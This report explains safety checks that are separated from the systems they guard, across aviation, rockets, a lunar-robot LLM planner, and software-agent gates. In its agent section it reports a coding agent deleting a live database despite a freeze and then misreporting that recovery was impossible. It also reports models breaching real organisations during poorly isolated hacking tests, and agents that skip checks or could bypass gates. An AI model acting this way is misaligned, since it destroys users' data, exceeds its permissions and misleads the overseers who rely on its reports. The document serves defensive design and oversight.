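One way to separate the check from the planner is to let a small, well-tested program overrule the planner. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to control research from 1998 and to a 2001 paper that described it as using "simplicity to control complexity".

The main aviation document is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body wrote with drones in mind. It applies to any "complex function" that did not go through aviation's usual design checks, such as an autopilot based on machine learning. Four trusted components surround that function:

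- The input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees and comparing measurements with one another.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's commands or both with a threshold.
- The recovery function is a controller that can keep the aircraft safe, perhaps by levelling off or climbing.
- The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function, and always from exactly one of them.

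The threshold has to leave enough room for the recovery. Suppose a drone must stay above 30 metres and is descending at 5 metres a second. If the monitor and switch take one second to react, the drone loses 5 metres, and if the recovery function needs another 8 metres to stop the descent, the threshold must be at least 43 metres. At twice the speed, the drone loses 10 metres during the delay and, with the same braking, 32 metres during the recovery, so the threshold rises to 72 metres. The standard allows a threshold that changes in this way. It recommends safety margins and specifying an acceptable rate of false alarms, because too cautious a threshold would make the system repeatedly take control from an autopilot that was flying safely.

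The US Air Force already uses this design to keep F-16 fighters from hitting the ground. In the F-16, the untrusted "complex function" is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system takes over when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands back control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The design protects an aircraft only where the monitor can recognise the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. In the standard's notation, the protected region is

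D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M,

where D_M contains all the situations that at least one monitor covers and D_RF all those from which at least one recovery function works. For instance, a drone with a terrain map of two valleys, but enough power to climb out of only one, has protection only in that one. The designer must make sure that the system operates only inside the protected region.

The same test is useful for cars, although the standard wasn't written for them. If a car has no sensor that can detect a person beneath it, no monitor covers that danger, so pulling over after hitting a pedestrian lies outside the protected region. The pullover was also a kind of recovery function, meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision. A recovery manoeuvre can therefore have its own precondition, and a monitor that switches to the wrong manoeuvre may cause the injury it is meant to prevent.

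A safety assessment determines how rigorously the designer must develop the trusted components. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, say this rigor must match what the complex function would have needed. This makes the monitor reliable but doesn't make it independent. The standard lets multiple monitors use different methods and inputs but doesn't require it. If the autopilot and the monitor read the same altimeter and it sticks at 80 metres, the monitor will find nothing wrong as the drone descends. The compulsory consistency checks may catch this, but only if another measurement disagrees with the altimeter.

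ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active. When it came out, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such functions, and the standard was meant to help fill that gap.

### Destroying a rocket that leaves its course

Rocket engineers have long kept the safety check separate from the system that controls the rocket. The hazardous action is continuing to fly, and its precondition is that the rocket stays within limits that protect people on the ground. If the rocket goes outside those limits, a flight termination system destroys it.

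Traditionally, radars on the ground tracked a rocket, and a safety crew could destroy it by radio command. Many newer rockets carry an autonomous unit instead. Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* describes one such unit, developed with NASA's help, as an independent, self-contained subsystem. The unit compares data from several sensors with limits set for that mission and ends the flight if the rocket can't correct the problem.

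An older US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), required the tracking system that informed the safety crew to have at least two sources of position data that were independent of each other, with at least one also independent of any guidance system on the vehicle. If a guidance computer calculates that the rocket is 5 kilometres west of its true position, it will steer 5 kilometres too far east and still report that the rocket is on course. A safety system that took its position data from that computer would miss the error, however well its own software worked.

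Another of the older rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), required an analysis predicting that the termination system would work 999 times in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. Proving this by trials alone would take about 2,995 successes in a row, because 0.999 to the power of 2,995 is just under 0.05. No company could afford that many launches, so the evidence has to come largely from component tests and analysis. The rule also required batteries to have at least 150 per cent of the capacity needed in flight, plus enough for checks and delays before launch.

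These rules are no longer in force. FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch and re-entry licensing would take place under a single rule, Part 450, which replaces four older ones. Part 450 sets the reliability required of the termination system according to the harm a failure could cause. It measures that harm as conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. According to guidance in the Federal Register (2025), an operator that relies on ending the flight to meet the safety criteria needs a "highly reliable" system if any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control. A failure that would hurt one person in every 50 occurrences is above that threshold. A less reliable system is enough if the average is between 0.001 and 0.01, as with a failure that would hurt one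 person in every 500 occurrences.

The FAA describes Part 450 as a performance-based rule that gives companies more ways to comply. That leaves room for better designs, but an inspector can verify a separate position source more easily than a reliability prediction. An operator that shared sensors between guidance and termination would need very good evidence that one fault could not give both wrong data.

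An autonomous safety system can make the correct decision and still be too slow to carry it out, as SpaceX's Starship showed in April 2023. According to the company's account in *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023), the system issued a destruct command and fired all its detonators as expected, but there was an "unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up. Tests of the sensors and the decision software could not have revealed this weakness, because it came after the decision.

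### Lunar robots and actions they cannot undo

A rocket's termination unit watches one condition throughout the flight, while a repair robot may perform dozens of different actions, each with its own preconditions. Measuring all of them would make the robot very slow. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring preconditions only before actions the robot could not undo.

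The main example is a simulated uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. A power unit shuts down because a module inside has failed, and it shuts down again after a reset. The spare listed in the inventory doesn't work. The only working modules are in other units that are switched on, and removing one does permanent damage to its connector. The rover therefore needs permission from Earth, which takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

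A language model plans the repair. It can generate a sequence of steps that nobody wrote in advance, but it may propose removing the module immediately, based on the assumption that permission will arrive. Huang and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and use a separate program, the executor, to control which of the model's proposed steps the rover carries out.

An action counts as irreversible if the rover cannot restore the earlier state through any sequence of reversible actions. The only irreversible actions in this domain are removing a module from a live unit and handing over cargo, which locks into place at its destination. Driving, pressing buttons and picking things up count as reversible.

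The executor keeps a list of several hundred statements about the base, each marked true, false or undecided. Surveyed facts, such as the positions of the units, start as true. After that, only measurements can change the list. The table follows one of these statements, "the delivery stand is free".

| Event | Stored value |
|---|---|
| The inventory lists the stand as empty | Undecided |
| The planner assumes that the stand is empty | Undecided |
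| The rover examines the stand and finds nothing on it | True |
| The rover puts a container there and its measurements confirm this | False |
| The rover tries to lift the container off, but the measurements are inconclusive | Undecided |

In the last row, the rover loses information it previously had. A system with only two values would have to guess whether the container had moved. A third value for "the space under the car is clear" might also have helped the Cruise software.

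Huang and colleagues call their method asymmetric knowledge-level replanning, or AKR. It repeats these steps:

1. The rover reads the equipment's telemetry, which costs no time, and stops if it has verified every part of the goal.
2. It carries out any measurements left over from the previous round.
3. The planner proposes a sequence of actions. The executor works through up to 16 of them, reading the telemetry again before each.
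4. If a precondition is false, the executor drops the plan and requests another.
5. If an action is reversible and a precondition is undecided, the rover tries it anyway. If it can't verify the result, it must measure that precondition before relying on it again.
6. If an action is irreversible and a precondition is undecided, the rover waits. The executor finds the cheapest set of measurements that would settle every undecided precondition in time, and the rover makes them before the planner is called again. If no such set exists, the rover stops and holds.

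Permission from Earth is another precondition, and the rover can check it only by asking Earth. The request takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send the request by 616.5 seconds. Suppose that at 612 seconds the rover needs both permission and a reading of a serial plate, which takes 5.7 seconds. Reading the plate first would delay the request until 617.7 seconds, which is too late, so the executor makes the request first.

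### Why the planner can be wrong

Under the safety theorem's assumptions, the rover never starts an irreversible action whose precondition is false, however bad its planner is and even if every entry in the inventory is false.

The proof first shows that every decided value on the list always matches the world. It does so by induction, showing that the list starts out correct and that no event can make it wrong:

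- A measurement writes down the true value, because the theorem assumes that measurements are right.
- After an action, a conclusive result writes down the true value, while an inconclusive one writes "undecided", which can't be false.
- Statements that the action doesn't affect stay the same both in the world and on the list.
- A few conditions, such as a circuit breaker's position, can change by themselves, but the rover reads these immediately before every action.

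An irreversible action starts only if the list marks every precondition as true. Decided values match the world, so every precondition is then true. The argument doesn't rely on the planner's claims, because the planner can't write to the list.

A second theorem gives the minimum time that any method that acts only on verified knowledge must spend determining whether the preconditions hold. In the detailed simulations, AKR set up measurements before an irreversible action 19 times, and in 17 of those cases it spent exactly this minimum, which was a single plate reading of 5.7 seconds.

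### What happened in the simulations

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two other rules. All three used the same executor and differed only in when they allowed an action. FF-Replan acts unless a precondition is known to be false. The K-replanner rule requires every precondition to be true before any action, reversible or not. The hazard figures come from 21,000 simplified trials per rule, in which no measurement was wrong. The times come from 27 detailed simulations per rule, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the planner.

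| Rule | Reversible action | Irreversible action | Trials with a hazardous action | Median mission time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF-Replan | Allowed unless known false | Allowed unless known false | About 7% | 801 seconds |
| AKR | Allowed unless known false, one guess each | Must be known true | None | 991 seconds |
| K-replanner | Must be known true | Must be known true | None | 1,098 seconds |

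In some trials every inventory entry was false, and in others the researchers sabotaged every plan containing an irreversible action. The sabotage made little difference because plans made under FF-Replan were already unsafe. Without sabotage, only 48 of 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included a measurement before that action. Huang and colleagues also ran FF-Replan through 7,000 similar trials with faulty sensors. Of the combined 28,000 trials, 2,033 contained a hazardous action. In 1,405 of these the rover had never checked the false precondition, and in 616 it had checked but got an inconclusive answer.

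AKR and the K-replanner rule were equally safe in these trials, so the safety came from their shared rule for irreversible actions. The K-replanner rule's stricter treatment of reversible actions slowed the rover without making it safer, and sometimes left it stuck. The rover needs an empty gripper to read a serial plate. If it isn't sure what it is holding, it has to put the object down, but under the K-replanner rule it can't do that until it knows that a stand is free, and it may only be able to learn that by reading a plate.

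In 58 detailed simulations under AKR, the language model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times in normal operation, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor, which is designed to stop this kind of mistake, withheld all 23. Under FF-Replan, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals in 36 simulations, and eight were hazardous. Six were attempts to hand over cargo at an occupied stand that left the cargo on the ground.

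To achieve this safety, AKR took about 24 per cent more mission time than FF-Replan. Mission times exclude the planner's computation, which took a median of 744 seconds per run under AKR. Fixed procedures were faster for routine deliveries, at about 465 seconds against 1,201, but in their original form they completed none of the seven missions with unexpected complications. AKR completed 20 of its 21 runs on those missions.

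The 21,000 trials met the theorem's assumptions, under which hazardous actions are impossible, so finding none mainly shows that the program follows the proof. The detailed simulations are a more realistic test but a much smaller one, because 58 runs without a hazardous action are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 5 per cent.

### When the sensors are wrong

Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which the rover's measurements were sometimes wrong. They found no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates from 0.1 to 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, 2 trials in 1,000 included a hazardous action, and at 10 per cent, 4 in 1,000 did. The hazard rate is far below the error rate because an error causes a hazardous action only if it makes an unmet precondition of an irreversible action appear satisfied.

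These figures don't establish that 2 per cent is a safe limit. A count of zero in only 1,000 trials at that level is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, which is higher than the rate observed at 5 per cent.

In the detailed simulations, 40 of 5,537 measured values were wrong, or 0.72 per cent. Error rates ranged from 0.57 per cent for serial plates to 4.7 per cent for readings of what the gripper held, although there were only 64 gripper readings. The sensors were simulated, and the faulty-sensor trials drew each error independently. On the real Moon, dust or low sunlight could blind several cameras at once. As in the beta-factor calculation for pump B's flow sensors, a shared cause could make the real risk much higher. Huang and colleagues plan to test low-angle light and related visual failures next.

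### What the theorem needs from the designer

The theorem covers only the listed preconditions, so an unlisted one can lead to damage even when the sensors are good. Suppose a module can be removed safely only if a cable behind it is disconnected, and nobody listed this. The executor would measure the listed preconditions, find them satisfied and let the rover tear the cable, even though the proof is correct.

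The list of effects also has to be complete. If removing a module can nudge a neighbouring switch and the designer doesn't know this, the stored value for that switch may become wrong even if every measurement is correct. The theorem also assumes that nothing changes between the last telemetry reading and the start of the action. That is plausible at a base with no crew, but on a city street a pedestrian can step in front of a car in that time.

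It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible. The definition is based on what an action does when its preconditions hold, and the model assumes that a reversible action attempted under false conditions fails and changes nothing. This assumption did not always hold, even in the simulations. In five of the 58 AKR runs, an object ended up off its support, where the rover could not pick it up, although picking and placing counted as reversible. These losses don't meet Huang and colleagues' definition of hazardous actions, so the headline result doesn't include them.

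The same definition of reversibility could be dangerous for a car. A pullover would count as reversible because the car can drive back into the lane when the road is clear, so AKR would let the car pull over on the assumption that nobody was underneath. If someone was, the harm would be permanent. Vehicle designers should instead ask whether the car could undo the result of acting when the precondition is false, and require a measurement if it couldn't. Many more actions would then need a measurement, and a car can't stop to measure before every turn of the wheel. Continuous monitoring suits driving better, with a measurement required before actions such as moving off after a collision.

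### Performer and verifier in one machine

A machine can usefully verify its own preconditions if the part that checks does not depend on the evidence that led the other part to act. Using a separate program is not enough. The older rocket rule required a position source outside the guidance system, while the aviation standard allows monitors to use different inputs but does not require it. AKR achieves substantial separation by keeping the planner's claims out of the executor's list.

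The separation between planning and checking is not complete, however. In the detailed simulations, the language model that planned the repairs also answered the executor's questions about camera images. If the plan assumes that a stand is free, the model might misread an image as confirming it. The simulations provide little evidence either way, because only 14 of the checked values came from camera questions, and all 14 were right. Serial plates and telemetry provide better separation because their readings don't pass through the planner.

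An auditor could test a design by choosing one wrong reading at a time and tracing what it affects. If a single error can both prompt the dangerous action and satisfy its check, the machine has only a self-check, even if separate programs handle the two. The Cruise taxi appears to fail this test, because the same mistaken account of the collision prompted the pullover and provided no grounds for stopping it. A car that also had to sense that the space beneath it was clear before moving would pass the test for that condition.

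The same engineers may still write the planner, choose the sensors and draw up the list of preconditions. If none of them considers that a person might be under the car, separate evidence inside the machine won't help. The independent assessor should review the list and the classification of actions before the machine goes into service to catch such omissions.

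## Letting a software agent confirm its own preconditions

A software agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files or change records. Unlike a robot, it has no sensors to inspect what it is about to change, so it relies on its instructions, its memory and what its tools return. It can also delete a database before a person has time to read the command.

### A live database and a test network that was not sealed

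In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit that writes and runs software. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his public posts, the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

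That command would have been safe if the database had been a disposable copy, or if Lemkin had agreed to lose the data. Neither was true, and nothing outside the agent checked. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, like a danger tag on a valve that anyone can still turn. The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but a model generates such an explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did. The lunar rover's rule of measuring before every irreversible action would offer little protection if the agent decided which actions were irreversible.

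Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is better than asking the agent to check, because an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete the live one.

The second failure occurred in the networks where AI companies test how well their models can hack. The unconfirmed precondition was that these networks had no route from the practice targets to real computers. According to "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another such test. "Brief independent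 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files with one another.

An agent inside such a test can't easily confirm that the network is sealed off, because a good practice target looks like a real company's server. The testers can check before they start by trying to reach their own computer outside the network and confirming that the attempt fails. They should first make sure the computer can be reached from elsewhere, just as an electrician checks a voltage tester before trusting a reading of zero. Even then, they have confirmed only that the routes they tried are blocked, and only until someone changes the network's settings.

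### How well language models find their own errors

The easiest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent when it did this without outside feedback. That result is now out of date, since newer models often correct themselves while working through a problem.

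Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) planted the same errors in a message from the user and in what looked like the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models often corrected the user's error but left the identical one in their own text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models could apparently recognise most of these mistakes but did not check for them unprompted, much like the nurses who caught far more wrong-patient errors when a checklist prompted them. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better. But prompting a model to reread a conversation still can't reveal a fact that is missing from it, such as whether a database is live.

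Wang and colleagues, whose analysis of when a check is worthwhile appeared earlier, cite two measurements from 2026 that come closer to the moment of action. On a benchmark of outdated memories, the best model was only 55.2 per cent accurate, even after retrieving the newer evidence. In the other study, agents carried out an irreversible action and only then recognised that they should have declined.

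Their own experiment tested a safeguard that relied on confidence scores for an agent's memories, including some the language model reported itself. The safeguard triggered no checks and allowed about 395 of 400 unsafe actions. The researchers then recalibrated the scores using cases where they knew whether the memory was right. With the new scores, the safeguard triggered checks and allowed none of the 400 actions.

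Models also skip checks that their instructions require. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) ran five models as customer-service agents at a simulated bank, where an agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. When the agents had all the relevant policy documents, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, made a change too early in 41.7 per cent of tasks, and the other four did so in 3 to 10 per cent. Extra written guidance cut Haiku's rate to 15.6 per cent, but Haiku also completed fewer tasks. The guidance made little difference to the other models.

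A second model may not be an independent check, because different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

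If two models each get 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a program can catch some of the errors by stopping the action whenever the models disagree. If their errors were independent and each decision had four options, both would be wrong about 10 times and would agree on the same wrong answer about 3 times. But if both were wrong 50 times and agreed in 60 per cent of those cases, 30 errors would get through. The overlap of 50 is invented, but the example shows that a second model can catch most errors and still let through ten times as many as it would if the errors were independent. As with the separately written missile-defence programs, using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The second model also needs different evidence, because if it reads only the first agent's summary, it can't detect that the summary describes the wrong database.

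### A fixed checker for commands and edits

A verifier doesn't have to be another language model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a small program that inspects an agent's shell commands, the typed instructions that tell a computer to run programs. It makes three checks before a command runs:

1. The shell's own parser confirms that the command is grammatical.
2. A search confirms that the computer has the program the command names.
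3. The checker confirms that the program accepts the options in the command, by comparing them with its help text and manual.

The test used 1,986 valid commands and four equal groups of invalid ones, each with a different fault. The checker caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands but also rejected 198 of the valid ones, a false-block rate of 10.0 per cent. All 198 false blocks came from the third check, because the checker had failed to extract some real options from the help texts. The first two checks blocked no valid commands and caught every error of the kinds they covered.

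Four-fifths of the commands in this test were invalid, so a rejection was more likely to be correct than it would be in normal use. If only 2 per cent of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the checker would reject 19 of the 20 invalid ones and 98 of the 980 valid ones, so about five out of six rejections would be mistaken. Real agents may make even fewer of these errors. All 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid.

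Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails one of the first two checks, and warning when it fails the third. Ignoring one especially ambiguous type of option reduces false warnings to 7.0 per cent of valid commands. Detection did not fall in the test, but it could not have fallen, because the test contained no invalid options of that type.

The second experiment concerned edits to program files. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but somebody adds a line at the top before the edit arrives. The edit overwrites the wrong lines but still reports success. Althoubi calls this a silent failure, because no error message prompts the agent to try again.

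Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 files, determined the correct result of each edit in advance, and then shifted lines or altered the indentation in the files. The table shows what happened to single edits after the changes relevant to each method.

| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
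| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The figure of 99.1 per cent applies only to files whose lines had moved, and doesn't measure how often lines move in practice. On unchanged files, line numbers worked every time. An edit that quotes the old text includes its own precondition, because it can proceed only if that text is still there. An edit by line number has no such check, so it can change the wrong line, just as an operator told to close the third valve from the left will close the wrong one if someone has installed another valve before it.

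Approximate quotation has the best results in the table, but it is riskier when one edit changes several places. Each quoted passage is then shorter and easier to confuse with another, and the rate of silent errors rose to 39.3 per cent. Althoubi's most cautious method refuses short quotations and any match where another passage fits almost as well. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only about half of the single edits to changed files. If an agent can reread the file and try again, avoiding silent errors is usually worth completing fewer edits on the first attempt.

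### A gate on the tools that change records

Lim and colleagues tested a gate, which is software outside the agent's reasoning that allows or blocks each proposed action. They used a simulated bank from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), with 698 policy documents and 97 customer-service tasks. The gate's one rule was that the agent had to successfully log an identity verification before any tool could change the bank's records. If the agent tried to make a change too early, the gate blocked the change and told the agent to verify the customer.

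The experiment compared the gated agent with one that had no gate and one whose software divided each conversation into stages, such as greeting, verification and execution. This software sent the agent back to verification if it reached execution too soon. All three agents used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro and were given the relevant policy documents.

| Safeguard | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
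|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Check at the execution stage | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Gate on every tool that changes records | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

The stage-based check failed because the software had to infer which stage the conversation had reached, so it did not check changes that the agent made during what looked like another stage. Similarly, no inspector checked for the missing door-plug bolts because nobody had created a removal record. With another model and less reliable document searches, the stage-based check raised the share of tasks with an early change from 2.1 to 9.5 per cent.

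With the gate on the tools, none of the agent's 467 changes came before verification. Without any gate, 1.4 per cent of changes did, which would be six or seven out of 467. A working gate makes such changes impossible, so the zero mainly confirms that the gate worked as designed. The more useful finding is that the agent completed about as many tasks with the gate as without it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because each agent attempted each task only once, and the results are compatible with anything from a true loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of 17. DeepSeek-v4-Pro also rarely broke the rule without the gate. Haiku would have been a harder test, because the gate would have had to intervene in many more of its tasks.

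The gate relies on a log entry that does not prove the caller is the customer. Under the bank's policy, the agent compares two of four personal details, such as a date of birth or an email address, with the customer's record and then logs the verification. If the logging tool only stores what the agent enters, the entry shows only that the agent claimed to have made the comparison. Even if the tool compares the details itself, the entry shows only that the caller knew two of them, so a thief with stolen details would still pass.

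*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) used the same simulated bank but replaced the honest customers with fraudulent ones. The four agents it tested resisted the fraud in only 49 to 65 per cent of 107 tasks. Some of these tasks required the agent to recognise that basic personal details are enough for a routine enquiry but not for every high-risk change. The evaluation is preliminary, with one attempt per task.

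The rule Lim and colleagues describe also doesn't tie verification to a particular account. A stronger gate would compare the details without relying on the agent, and then allow changes only to that customer's accounts. For high-risk changes, it could require evidence that a thief is less likely to have, such as confirmation through the customer's registered phone.

### A gate that decides what to check

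A bank can write one rule for all its customers, but a personal assistant may need to check different things before each action. The gate that Wang and colleagues built makes a new list of the facts that each action depends on. For a text message, these might include the recipient's number and whether the phone has a mobile connection. The gate estimates how likely each remembered fact is to be wrong, then runs a check if the result could change the decision enough to make the check worthwhile.

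Two checks can be worth making together even when no single check is. If an action needs both a correct number and a working connection, confirming only one may still leave too much risk. The gate therefore searches for useful pairs when it finds no useful single check. In development tests, this feature raised the share of safe actions that went ahead from 17 per cent to 100 per cent.

The main test used a simulated phone assistant whose memories were sometimes out of date. Wang and colleagues judged the gate on 600 tasks, repeated with three sets of simulated check results. In 200 of these tasks the agent's first proposal was safe, and in 400 it was not. The tasks ended in three ways:

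- In 265 tasks, or 44 per cent, the gate approved an action. These were all 200 safe proposals and 65 new proposals that the agent made after the gate had rejected its first.
- In 191 tasks, the agent finished without an approved action after feedback from the gate, for instance because the phone was already in the state the user wanted.
- In 144 tasks, the gate declined to act.

The gate let through none of the 400 unsafe first proposals, but its score of zero harmful actions doesn't cover the 65 later proposals. The 44 per cent is low because the researchers had made most of the first proposals unsafe; the gate blocked no safe ones. Extra checks don't help much if the agent goes ahead on weak evidence. A policy that ran every available check but acted more readily on the answers let an unsafe first proposal through in 23.7 per cent of tasks and cost more than the gate.

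Overall, however, the agent caused harm in 45 of the 640 tasks (7 per cent). In 40 of the 640, it started with the wrong action or misunderstood what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues left these 40 out of the gate's score but included them in the overall figure. For example, a user might ask the agent to text Anna, and it prepares a message to Ben. Ben's number is correct and the phone has a signal, so every fact on the gate's list is true and the message goes to the wrong person. Wang and colleagues give no full breakdown, but at least five of the harmful outcomes must have come from the 600 tasks on which they judged the gate, presumably through actions that the agent proposed later and the gate approved.

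With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, the overall harm rate was 15.8 per cent, while the gate's own score remained zero. A buyer of such a system therefore needs the overall figure. A simplified version of the gate also did worse in a second simulated environment, where it allowed harmful actions in 7.9 per cent of the tasks it was judged on and held back about 30 per cent of the safe proposals.

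### What these checks leave out

The tasks that Wang and colleagues excluded involve failures of intent, where the action is possible and permitted but isn't what the user wanted. The other two checks don't cover intent either. Althoubi's checker would allow a correctly typed command to delete the wrong folder. At the simulated bank, about 28 per cent of the changes that DeepSeek-v4-Pro made without a gate differed from the reference answer in details such as the account or the amount, and confirming the customer's identity doesn't correct these errors. Before an expensive or irreversible action, the agent can show the user exactly what it is about to change and wait for approval, though people who see such requests all day may start approving them without reading them.

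A gate also can't check a condition that nobody has listed. The command that wiped Lemkin's database evidently ran, so it would have passed all three of Althoubi's checks, none of which tests whether a database is live. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete list. For familiar tools, their gate's list included every critical condition, and the gate allowed no harmful actions. In an unfamiliar domain, the list missed about 8 per cent of the critical conditions, and harmful actions rose to 15 per cent of cases.

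Some conditions depend on what happened earlier. In one of Pai and Xian's scenarios, a caller admits that some money belongs to other people, then asks to move it between two accounts with the same owner. The bank would normally allow such a transfer, so a gate that looks only at the request will let it through.

Conditions can also change after the check. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, one verification covers the rest of the conversation, even if the caller later says something that casts doubt on it. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the hidden change happens before the agent starts, so the results provide little evidence about changes between a check and an action. A database can prevent such changes to its own records by checking and acting in one step. For example, an agent can request that a record be deleted only if it is still at version 7, and the request fails if someone has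 edited the record in the meantime. Railway interlocking similarly locks the points until the train has passed. No such lock exists for conditions outside the database, such as whether the customer still wants the record deleted.

Finally, an agent might work against the check. Althoubi explicitly assumes that the agent makes mistakes but doesn't try to game the checker, and recommends a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, for cases where it might. The bank's gate has a simpler weakness, since the agent itself creates the log entry that opens it. The gate also has to be the only way to perform the action. If an agent has both a guarded deletion tool and the database's master password, it can bypass the gate without bad intent, just because using the password is quicker. The safest arrangement is to keep the password in the gate, where the agent can't see it.

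### Questions for judging a system

An organisation can find most of these weaknesses by asking four questions before it gives an agent access to anything important. The table gives the answers for the three experiments.

| Question | Althoubi's command checker | Lim and colleagues' gate | Wang and colleagues' gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the list of conditions? | The designer, once for all commands | The designer, from the bank's policy | A language model and fixed rules, for each action |
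| Where does the evidence come from? | The computer and its help texts | A log entry made by the agent | The agent's memory and simulated checks |
| How old can it be? | As old as the stored list of options | As old as the conversation | New if checked, otherwise as old as the memory |
| What happens when it is missing? | The option check lets the command through | The gate blocks the change | The gate declines if the risk is too high |

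The people who write the list should include someone who has dealt with the consequences of a mistake, such as an engineer who restores lost databases. They also need to decide which actions the gate covers. Lim and colleagues counted transferring a customer to a human colleague as a change to the bank's records. If the gate uses the same definition, callers who can't prove their identity can't reach a person through that tool, though they may be the ones who need to.

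For each piece of evidence, an auditor should ask whether a mistake by the agent could have produced it. An agent's statement that it is connected to a test database fails this check, because an agent that mistook a live database for a test one would say the same thing. A label returned by the database is better, provided the agent can't edit the label and someone has confirmed that live databases are labeled as live.

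How old a confirmation can be depends on how quickly the condition can change. An agent should confirm which database it is connected to immediately before deleting anything. Stored technical facts also go out of date. Althoubi's checker extracts a program's options once and keeps them, so after the program is updated, the checker could reject a new option or accept one that no longer exists. The system should record when it obtained each fact and discard those that are too old.

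When evidence is missing, a checker should allow some actions and refuse others. Althoubi's checker couldn't extract any options for about 9 per cent of programs, and it allows their commands if they pass the first two checks. That is reasonable for a routine command, because a wrong option often produces an error message that the agent can act on. It would be a bad rule for deleting data. If a gate can't establish whether a database is live, it should assume that it is and refuse the deletion. An auditor can test this on a disposable copy by switching off the source of the label that shows whether the database is live, then asking the agent to delete a record.
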